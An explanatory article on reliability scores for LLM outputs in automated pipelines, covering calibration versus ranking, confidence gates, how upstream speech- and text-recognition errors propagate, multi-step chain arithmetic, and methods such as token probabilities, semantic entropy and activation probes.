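# Reliability scores for AI outputs used by later processing steps: how errors propagate and how mitigations are tested

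## What a reliability score is and what it is meant to stop

A reliability score is a number attached to an AI system's output, meant to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. Someone who chats with a model can often judge its answers, or at least look them up. But companies also use large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) to read invoices, fill in medical records and turn documents into database entries, and in these cases the output often goes next to another program.

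A pipeline is a chain of processing steps in which the output of one step is the input of the next. Steps before a given step are upstream of it, and steps after it are downstream. An upstream error can reach the final output unnoticed. Reliability scores let downstream steps treat doubtful outputs differently from sound ones.

### A wrong amount that looks right

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 invoices. A model extracts the amount due from each, getting 900 right and 100 wrong. A program then converts the amounts into euros, adds them up for each supplier and pays. This program receives only the list of amounts, not the invoices.

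Suppose an invoice is for $1,480.00 and the model returns $1,840.00. Before paying, the program checks that the field contains a positive number with two decimals and that the currency exists. The wrong amount passes, as any plausible amount would, because the checks never compare it with the invoice. The program overpays the supplier by $360. If the model had returned an empty field, the program would have stopped and somebody would have looked at the invoice. This is why Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, calls a silently wrong extraction more dangerous than a visibly absent one.

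A silent failure is a wrong output that a pipeline passes on without warning. In the example as it stands, all 100 wrong amounts are silent failures if they are well-formed.

Models can follow a required format and still fill it with wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the answer's required fields and their types. On 5,000 text records, most of the models followed the schema more than 95% of the time, but between 17% and 31% of the individual values were wrong, depending on the model. In one record, from a set of meeting transcripts, the participants gave the age of a product's target market as "15 to 35 years" and a model wrote "25 to 35". A schema check cannot catch that error. Forcing three of the models to follow the schema while they generated their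 answers barely changed the share of correct values.

Those error rates should be discounted somewhat. The scoring required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American", and a response that broke the schema scored zero on every value. The company behind the benchmark also included its own model in the comparison, though that model did not rank first. Even with these caveats, there is still a gap between valid form and correct content, and an exact match is the right standard for a payment.

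The invented error rate of 10% isn't unrealistically high either. Kumar ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,339 fields sampled from real business invoices, and it got about 26% of them wrong. The fields included addresses, tax numbers and line items, so the error rate for totals alone may well be lower.

Stricter checks catch only some errors. If the invoice lists a net amount, a tax and a gross amount, a program can test whether the first two add up to the third. That would expose the swapped digits in $1,840.00 if the model had read the other two figures correctly. The test can't be run on an invoice that shows only a total. A program can also search the scanned page for the extracted number, but this won't catch a model that copies last month's balance instead of the amount due, because that balance is also on the page.

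### The cause, the wrong value and the failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. All three can easily be called "errors", but they happen at different times and call for different remedies. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. A failure happens when the service a user receives deviates from correct service.

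In the invoice example, the fault might be a smudge on the scan or a weakness in the model that makes it swap digits. The error is the entry 1,840.00 in the list of amounts. The failure is the wrong payment in the supplier's bank account.

An error doesn't always become a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it first. If the company cancels the order before the payment date, the entry of 1,840.00 doesn't lead to a wrong payment. The number of wrong values therefore differs from the number of wrong payments.

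The labels also depend on where one draws the system boundary. Considered as a system by itself, the extraction step has already failed when it hands over 1,840.00, because the payment program is its user. For the payment program, the same event is an external fault that causes an error in its own state. "Silent failure" here means this kind of failure in what one step delivers to the next, whether or not a supplier ever notices.

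In the older literature, "silent failure" can have nearly the opposite meaning. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers no output at all, and they call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

### What the number means

A reliability score can help after an error has occurred but before it causes a failure. For example, it can mark an entry read from a poor scan as doubtful before the payment goes out, though it can't fix the scan itself.

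An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. As Alves and Vermeersch (2026) note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, this process doesn't yield the probability that the answer as a whole is correct. That probability has to be estimated, and one easy way is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 along with the amount. A score that the model supplies in this way is its confidence. Other scores come from outside the model, for instance from a separate program that compares the extracted amount with the scan.

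Whatever its origin, a score can be good or bad in two respects, and it's surprisingly easy to have one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between scores and the observed frequency of correct outputs. For example, if a score is calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ranking quality is how well the score places correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

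Suppose a program gives each of the 1,000 invoice amounts a score of 0.9. Since 900 of them are correct, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help find the 100 wrong ones. Every correct amount ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with a constant score of 0.6.

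Scores can also separate correct amounts from wrong ones perfectly without being accurate probabilities. Suppose every correct amount has a score of 0.97 and every wrong one has a score of 0.96. The AUROC is 1, and a cutoff of 0.965 separates the two groups perfectly, but 0.96 is far too high for amounts that are all wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two answers, one right and one wrong, to show that neither property guarantees the other.

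Poor calibration is the less serious of the two defects because it is much easier to repair. An engineer can use some checked examples to fit a rising curve that changes the scores' values but keeps their order. In the last case, a curve that maps 0.97 to nearly 1 and 0.96 to nearly 0 fully corrects the scores. But if a thousand outputs share the same score, no curve can separate them, because it would give them all the same new score.

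Alves and Vermeersch found both situations in real data. They compared several scores for a small Google model's answers to 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage supplied with the question. The model had 2 billion parameters. The confidence it stated with each answer differed from the observed accuracy by only 0.07 on average, but had an AUROC of 0.57. A simple classifier they trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations was off by 0.22 and had an AUROC of 0.88. Rescaling reduced the classifier's average gap to 0.006 and left its AUROC unchanged. Anyone who compared the raw scores on calibration alone would have chosen the model's stated confidence over the better classifier.

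Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at the Singapore bank OCBC, saw much the same weakness in two more capable models that read invoices and order forms. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, they report that the models' own confidence signals reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.74. The smaller model's size may therefore not be the only reason it judges itself poorly.

When a well-calibrated score is poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, using it to filter out errors also removes many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated such a score, with an AUROC of 0.71, for a system that got 25% of its answers wrong. The system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

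### What a gate does

The most direct way to use a score is a gate, a rule that uses a score or check to accept, reject or escalate an output before the next step. In the invoice example the company could pay automatically whenever the score reaches some threshold, whose choice is a problem in its own right, and send the other invoices to a clerk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the result looks like this:

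| | Correct amounts | Wrong amounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Rejected | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of all outputs that the gate accepts, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted outputs, here 20 of 800, or 2.5%. Generalized risk is the number of accepted wrong outputs as a share of all outputs, including the rejected ones, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Without the gate, the company would have paid 100 wrong amounts, so the gate cut silent failures from 100 to 20.

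Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* how the two risks differ. Selective risk is the chance that an output is wrong once the gate has accepted it. A supplier who has just received an automatic payment faces a 2.5% chance that the amount is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance, before the gate has decided, that an output will be wrong and still be accepted. An invoice that has just arrived has a 2% chance of becoming this kind of silent failure.

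A stricter gate might accept only 400 amounts, 10 of them wrong. Its selective risk is still 2.5%, but its generalized risk is 1%, half what it was before, and the clerk now has 600 invoices to read instead of 200. Selective risk without coverage doesn't show these differences, and even a gate that accepts only one amount has a selective risk of zero if that amount is correct.

In the table, 40% of the rejected amounts are wrong, compared with 10% of all amounts. The clerk therefore finds 80 wrong amounts in the 200 rejected invoices, whereas 200 invoices drawn at random would contain about 20. The other 120 rejected amounts are correct and wait for a check they didn't need. Jin and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile in banking, because reviewing a correct value reduces efficiency a little, while a wrong value accepted without review is a financial or compliance error.

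These quantities have been measured for Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, used as a gate on the small model's answers. Before gating, 81% of the answers were correct. With the threshold set so that 95% of the accepted answers were correct, coverage was 62%, selective risk was 5% and generalized risk was about 3%. Of the rejected answers, 43% were wrong.

All these rates count each wrong amount as one error, whether it is off by a cent or by a misplaced decimal point, which is crude for payments. The definitions of Traub and colleagues allow any measure of error in place of the count, so a company could add up the errors in euros instead.

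The gate doesn't change the model, which still misreads 100 invoices in every 1,000. If the company looks only at complaints from suppliers, it may see fewer failures and not notice that the model is still making these errors.

### Three uses of a score

Scores can be used to stop an output, as when the gate holds back an amount with a low score until the clerk has read the invoice. They can also be used to pass on the output's uncertainty, as when the program reports the total owed as a range that reflects how doubtful the amounts are. Finally, they can help correct the final result, as when the company checks a sample of invoices by hand and uses the scores and the errors it finds to adjust the total for the whole batch.

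A score that works for one of these uses may not work for another. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, observe that a useful ordering is mostly enough for deciding which outputs to inspect first, while automatic control of the next step needs a threshold that keeps its meaning over time. When a later calculation uses the score, as it does in the range for the total, its numerical value matters too. A gate could use the scores of 0.97 and 0.96 to stop every wrong payment, but a program that took them at face value would calculate about 31 wrong amounts in a batch that has 100.

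## How an upstream error becomes a downstream failure

Whether a wrong value causes a failure depends largely on what the next step does with it. Suppose the model reads the $1,480 invoice as $1,840 and sends that number to four hypothetical programs. A payment program passes the error through unchanged and overpays by $360. A budgeting program that multiplies the monthly bill by twelve amplifies the error to $4,320. A program that only checks whether the bill exceeds a $1,000 approval limit absorbs the error, because both amounts are above the limit. A language model that compares the bill with last month's $1,480 might rewrite the error as "spending with this supplier rose by about a quarter", which is harder to check against the invoice because it doesn't contain the wrong number.

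Researchers have observed all four outcomes in real systems, mostly in pipelines that start with speech recognition or text recognition.

### Misheard questions

Many voice assistants use a speech recogniser to write a transcript and a language model to act on it. The language model never receives the recording. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speaker says "Heat down" against background noise and the recogniser writes "Feet down". The language model then picks the wrong object and the wrong action.

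Upstream errors cause downstream failures less often than one might expect from the number of misheard words. *VākQA* (2026) is a benchmark of spoken factual questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The speech recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the number of words spoken, was about 30%. Compared with correct transcripts, its transcripts led to worse answers on 11.9% of the questions and better answers on 4.8%. Answer quality didn't change on the other 83% or so, although the model would have answered some of those badly in any case. A single misheard word could still make an answer wrong. In one question, the recogniser misheard the word for ringworm, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

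In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) varied the amount of transcription error by turning 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, adding noise at seven levels and transcribing the recordings. Four language models then received each transcript along with a correct passage that contained the answer. Jung and Choi scored the answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. The models kept about 96% of the F1 they had reached on the original questions when 7% of the characters were wrong, and about 67% when half were wrong. The correct passage probably helped by narrowing down what the question could be about.

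Some small errors are very damaging, which is not visible in these averages. One model had an F1 of 0.65 on the 1,206 transcripts that differed from the question by exactly one character, compared with 0.82 on the full set of correctly written questions. The comparison is rough, because questions that produce recognition errors may be harder than average. But there is good reason to expect a large effect in Korean, where a single syllable often has its own meaning. In one of Jung and Choi's examples, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty".

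Better language models didn't solve this. All four lost a similar proportion of their score, which suggests that the transcript had lost information that no later step could restore. Jung and Choi also added a sentence warning the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. The warning barely affected the two largest models and made the other two slightly or noticeably worse. I would not expect such a warning to help much, since it's the same for every question and doesn't indicate which word is doubtful.

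Another option is to remove the transcript. Jung and Choi compared one of their pipelines with a model that takes audio directly and is built on nearly the same language model. The audio model's F1 was 0.04 higher on clean speech and 0.11 higher in the loudest noise. Such models also make errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* describes one that correctly identified the kind of request but put "rock" where the speaker had asked for "rap". A pipeline with a correct transcript got it right.

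Whether an upstream error causes a downstream failure also depends on the task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a Persian benchmark, compares how well a model transcribes a recording with how well it answers a question about that recording. On tasks that require the model to carry the content over into its answer, the answers got steadily worse as the transcription did. On multiple-choice reasoning, transcription quality made little difference, and the failures had other causes.

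### Misread documents

Language models often receive text from scanned documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and the model writes an answer from what the search finds. Text recognition must first convert the scans into searchable text. A recognition error can cause the search to miss the right passage, or cause the model to misinterpret the passage after the search finds it.

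In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested ten recognition systems on 570 difficult business documents. One was a contract in which somebody had struck out a 90-day delivery deadline and a penalty of $5,000 a day and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The recogniser got every character right, so a character count would show no errors, but it dropped the strikethrough. The text then read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model couldn't tell which terms applied and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract.

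Sun and colleagues found the same pattern across documents in which formatting carries meaning. Recognition scored 82.9% on these documents and the final answers scored 52.8%, but these percentages measure different things. Comparing answers based on recognised text with answers based on a perfect transcript gives a fairer measure of the damage. For the recogniser with the best average score, answer accuracy was 41 percentage points lower than with the perfect transcript, while the search step found only 11 points less of the evidence, so most of the harm came after the search. The researchers wrote the questions for these documents by hand to ask about underlined, bold or coloured text, so the loss on ordinary questions would presumably be smaller.

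Watermarks had nearly the opposite effect. Recognition scored 80.5% on watermarked pages, slightly worse than on the formatted documents, but the answers scored 90.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to watermarks damaging scattered characters while leaving the structure of the page intact. A reader can guess a missing letter from the words around it, but can't tell from the surrounding text that a strikethrough has been lost.

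An earlier benchmark measures absorption more directly. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 8,498 questions about 1,261 documents and deliberately damaged the text. When they damaged the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, about half of the correct answers from a model with 7 billion parameters still came from damaged evidence. A model ten times larger recovered from an additional 9.4% of cases when the damage affected only formatting codes, but from only an additional 3.5% when it affected the content. This fits the Korean result, in that a stronger model can handle messy presentation but can't do much about missing information.

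Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual measure of recognition quality, the number of character edits needed to correct the text, predicts downstream harm poorly. The recogniser MinerU needed fewer edits than its competitor Marker, but the search step found less of the evidence in MinerU's text (a score of 50, compared with 57 for Marker's). Even with the best recogniser they tested, the whole pipeline scored 14% lower than with perfect text. The recognisers are from 2024 or early 2025, so that figure is likely out of date.

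### Corrections that hide an error

Some pipelines add a step to clean up errors, but this step can turn an error into a more plausible one. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), GPT-4 was instructed to correct speech transcripts while preserving their meaning. One transcript contained a garbled version of "Duolingo", a language-learning app. GPT-4 misinterpreted it and inserted something unrelated, which made the transcript worse.

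GPT-4's corrections to transcripts from Whisper, a strong speech recogniser, brought no improvement on average by most measures. Keeping only the successful corrections would have improved the results, so the others did enough damage to cancel the benefit. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) warns that the overall word error rate hides such damage and recommends reporting a "break-rate" next to it.

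The damage is also harder to find afterwards. "Feet down" is an odd command for a heating system, and a simple check might flag it. If a correction step changed it to "Sit down", the result would be a normal English command with no trace of the original mistake. Something somewhat similar happened in the contract example, where the model's output referred to "drafting errors" and so turned a recognition problem into a claim about the people who wrote the contract.

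### The arithmetic of chains

Most pipelines have several steps that can go wrong, and the errors don't simply add up from step to step. In *VākQA*, machine translation of the correct question text lowered the answer score from 3.63 to 2.74. Four pipelines that used both speech recognition and translation scored between 2.44 and 2.80, so the best of them did no worse than the pipeline with translation alone.

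The simplest model of a chain assumes that every step must succeed for the result to be correct, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find how many steps a chain can have before its success rate falls to a given level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of 50%, the chain can have 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step allows a chain about ten times as long.

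Independence is a strong assumption. If one step reads the amount on an invoice and another reads the currency, a bad scan can make both fail. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the successes of the two steps. Suppose both steps succeed 90% of the time. If they are independent, both succeed on 81% of invoices. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and both succeed on 85.5%. Each step still fails on 100 invoices in every 1,000, but now they fail together on 55 invoices rather than 10, which leaves more invoices with no failure at all.

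Correlation between failures can change the result only within limits. If two steps each succeed on 90% of invoices, both succeed on at least 80% (if they never fail on the same invoice) and at most 90% (if they always fail on the same ones). For twenty 99% steps, the range is 80% to 99%. Multiplying the rates gives 82%, which is close to the worst case. Multiplying accurate success rates is therefore much more likely to give an estimate that is far too pessimistic than one that is far too optimistic.

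### Why calibrated scores can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the reliability scores of a pipeline's steps can give the wrong score for the final result, even when every step's score is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coin toss.

Suppose both steps of a two-step pipeline succeed if a single flip of a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half of the time, so a constant score of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product of the scores is 1/4, but the pipeline succeeds half of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the scores are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the pipeline never succeeds because one of the two steps always fails.

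Two pipelines with the same scores can therefore have true success rates of 1/2 and 0. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help distinguish the pipelines, because the scores are already calibrated.

Counting a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards fixes the case of the pipeline that always fails, but not the case where both steps succeed on heads. Lin and colleagues consider this definition and suggest that it removes the problem. In the pipeline that always fails, the first step leaves the task impossible to complete, so a score of 1/2 is no longer calibrated for that step. When both steps succeed on heads, each step still succeeds half of the time, so the product of their scores is still 1/4, although the pipeline succeeds with probability 1/2. The definition is also hard to use while a pipeline is running, because nobody knows yet whether the task can still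 succeed.

There is a product that always gives the right answer. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

and so on to the last step. When both steps succeed on heads, this gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. When the second step succeeds on tails, it gives 1/2 × 0 = 0. For the two 90% steps with a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds 95% of the time once the first has succeeded, and 0.9 × 0.95 is again 85.5%.

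These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Estimating the one for step 21 requires test runs in which the first 20 steps all succeeded. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 360 of 1,000 runs meet that requirement. Dependence between steps also matters more late in a chain. For example, a step might succeed in 90% of all runs, with a correlation of 0.2 between its success and the success of every earlier step. If 90% of runs reach that step without an error, it succeeds in 92% of those error-free runs. If only half do, it succeeds in 96% of them.

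Lin and colleagues found clear evidence of this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which a model acts and then reads what happened. For both models they tested, multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimated how often a run was still free of errors after more than a few steps. In chains of ordinary questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four set-ups, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

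When steps tend to fail together, the product of accurate reliability scores is lower than the real success rate. If the product is much higher instead, the dependence between steps can't be the reason, and Lin and colleagues conclude that one should suspect the scores themselves.

### Retries and recovery

All of these formulas for whole chains assume that one failed step ruins the result, which is often false. A later step may work despite the error, as the language models did with watermarked pages, or the system may detect the failure and try again. Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that retry a failed step or change their plan, because the task can still succeed in such systems after a step fails.

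Whether a pipeline detects its failures can greatly affect how often it succeeds. A hypothetical pipeline of twenty independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 12% of the time without retries. If it detects every failure and retries once, with the same 90% chance, each step ends up correct 99% of the time and the pipeline succeeds 82% of the time. If it detects only half of the failures, it can't retry the rest, and it succeeds 32% of the time. A retry may also have less than a 90% chance of success. For example, if a smudge on a scan caused a wrong amount, a second attempt may well produce the same wrong amount.

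Some steps can't be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which does little harm, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in whether anyone can repair the failure.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Recovery is harder if an early error makes later errors more likely. This can happen when a language model works through a long task in one conversation, because its earlier answers, including the wrong ones, become part of the input for its next answer.

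Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that neither could explain the errors. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

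Accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just a wrong total being carried forward. They considered two explanations: the conversation was getting too long for the model, or the model's own mistakes were influencing it.

To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length mattered. But the drop was smaller for larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted more wrong answers, accuracy fell further, even for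 the largest models. The conversation was the same length in every case, so length can't explain the additional fall.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because language models learn by predicting likely continuations of a text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn worked less well. It helped one family of models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed.

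It's less clear how much this matters outside the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on more realistic tasks and estimated that something similar had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they are judgments about what went wrong, with no comparison run in which the early mistake was absent. The models are also from 2025, and newer models that reason before answering may not have the problem, but a pipeline that uses a cheaper model without this reasoning still could.

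If a single error already ruins the result, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate, but it matters when each output counts separately, as with a thousand invoices. A model that reads them all in one conversation could make more mistakes on later invoices because of its mistakes on earlier ones. In the running-total task, showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect considerably. Sinha and colleagues note that this works only if a step doesn't need the older turns. Reading an invoice usually doesn't require the earlier ones, so a company can start a new conversation for each.

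## How reliability scores are computed

Suppose a model returns $1,840.00 for a $1,480.00 invoice, and the company wants a reliability score for that amount before it pays. The score can come from the probabilities the model computed while writing the amount, the model's own estimate of its reliability, repeated attempts, the model's internal activations, or a checker outside the model. Most of these scores are computed for one step in isolation. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an output can therefore score well even when it builds on a wrong input from an earlier step.

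### Token probabilities

Suppose the model wrote the amount as five tokens, "1", ",", "840", "." and "00", with invented probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.55, 0.99 and 0.99. Their product, 0.53, is the probability of the whole sequence. The product shrinks with every extra token, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even if both are equally reliable. Many methods therefore average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives 0.88 here when converted back to a probability. Perplexity, a common score of this kind, is 1 divided by that number, or about 1.14. A higher perplexity means a less reliable answer.

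Another option is to look at the tokens the model didn't choose. At each position the model assigns a probability p to every token v in its vocabulary, and the entropy of that position, in the form given by *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), is

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Scores based on token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but not every provider reveals them. Goh and Mueller (2026) therefore had to leave token probabilities out of their tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

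A token probability describes how likely a piece of text is, given what the model has read. If a model is sure of a deadline but could write it as "30 days" or "thirty days", the two wordings split the probability, so each gets a lower probability than the deadline itself. A worse problem for a pipeline is that wrong values can get high probabilities. If text recognition has already turned 1,480 into 1,840, the model copies a clear number, and every token can have a probability near 1. Kumar blames this kind of copying for the weak results of token probabilities on invoices, where the average log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.705.

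### Asking the model

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with any model because it needs only text output. It adds a few tokens or one short call.

A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and use the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. Kadavath and colleagues studied this approach, now called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The method requires a token probability, but only for that one word.

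P(True) often ranks answers better than a stated number does. In a test on trivia questions in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while the stated number had 0.731. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 16 methods on 17 datasets, found a narrower gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.716 on question answering and the stated number had 0.685. On tool calls, where the model has to pick a function and fill in its arguments, P(True) had 0.629 and the stated number had 0.545, which is barely better than guessing.

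A model that evaluates its own answer uses the same knowledge, and usually the same reading of the document, that produced the answer, so a model that misread a digit may well misread it again when checking. Self-evaluation also depends on the model's ability. Ou and colleagues found that it worked better for Qwen3 models than for Llama 3.2 models, and better for the larger models within each family.

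Reliability is even harder to score on long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested agents, which are models that act over many steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A program can ask the question several times and score each answer by the share of attempts that return it. If seven of ten attempts return $1,480.00, that amount gets a score of 0.7. The program doesn't need access to the probabilities, but ten attempts require about ten times as much computation as one.

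The score is also coarse when it is based on few attempts. Kumar used five, so the score could take only six values, which limited the choice of thresholds for a gate. The score's AUROC was 0.744, not much above the 0.705 of the average log-probability, which needed only one attempt.

Sentences are harder to compare than amounts because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Kuhn and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024).

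In an invented example, a program asks a model ten times when payment is due under a contract. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The program collects the ten answers, all worded differently.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares them. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. Six answers mean "30 days after delivery", three mean "30 days after the invoice date" and one means "60 days after delivery".
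3. The program divides the size of each group by ten, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. It computes the entropy of these shares with the formula in *HalluScan* (2026), where pₖ is the share of group k:

H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, the ten different wordings would also give 2.30, even though six of the answers agree.

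*HalluScan* divides the entropy by its maximum, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. The result still needs calibrating before it can be read as the probability of an error. Other implementations, including the one in *CHORD* (2026), weight each group by its share of the answers' probability instead of by its number of answers, so they also need token probabilities.

Semantic entropy is also a score for the question as a whole, so it's 0.90 whether the pipeline passes on "30 days after delivery" or the lone "60 days after delivery". To score the answer it passes on, a program could use the share of sampled answers in that answer's group, which is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

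Now suppose the contract says "30 days after the invoice date", but the model misunderstands the clause in the same way every time. All ten answers are "30 days after delivery", so they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. A correct answer repeated ten times would get the same score. Taking more samples doesn't help if the model always makes the error. Even if it makes the error only 95% of the time, ten independent samples will all contain it in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰).

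High entropy isn't proof of an error either. If a contract has four signatories and the question asks for one, the model can give four different answers that are all correct.

Grouping the answers requires additional computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 judgments. An implementation can reduce this number by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group.

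### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as activations. A classifier can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany wrong answers. Researchers often call such a classifier a probe. A simple one, which *Role-Break in Attention Heads* uses as a baseline, takes the activations z of the last layer and computes

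score = σ(w · z + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on answers that somebody has already marked as right or wrong sets the weights w and the constant b.

Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. It is harder to get marked answers and access to the model's internals, which generally means running an open model oneself.

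Probes can work very well. One probe, Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, had an AUROC of 0.88. In tests by Li and colleagues, a probe called SAPLMA reached 0.810 for Llama-3.1-8B on question answering and 0.932 on tool calls. They trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another 20%, so the test examples were always similar in kind to the training examples. Conditions are much the same at a company that processes similar invoices every day, but they change when a new supplier uses a different layout.

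A probe is trained on answers already marked as correct or incorrect, so if the people or programs marking them overlook a kind of error, the probe learns to treat it as correct. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark their training answers. Replacing the language model also causes problems, because another model's activations follow different patterns. *CHORD* notes that many trained detectors can't be applied to a new model without adaptation.

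Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee a reliable score. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, CCS and HaloScope, which look for patterns related to truth in the activations without using labeled answers, scored 0.555 and 0.606, while perplexity, which requires no training, scored 0.760.

### Separate checkers

A second model can read the invoice and the extracted amount and judge whether they match. Machine translation has long used a similar method called quality estimation, in which a model predicts how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a correct version to compare it with.

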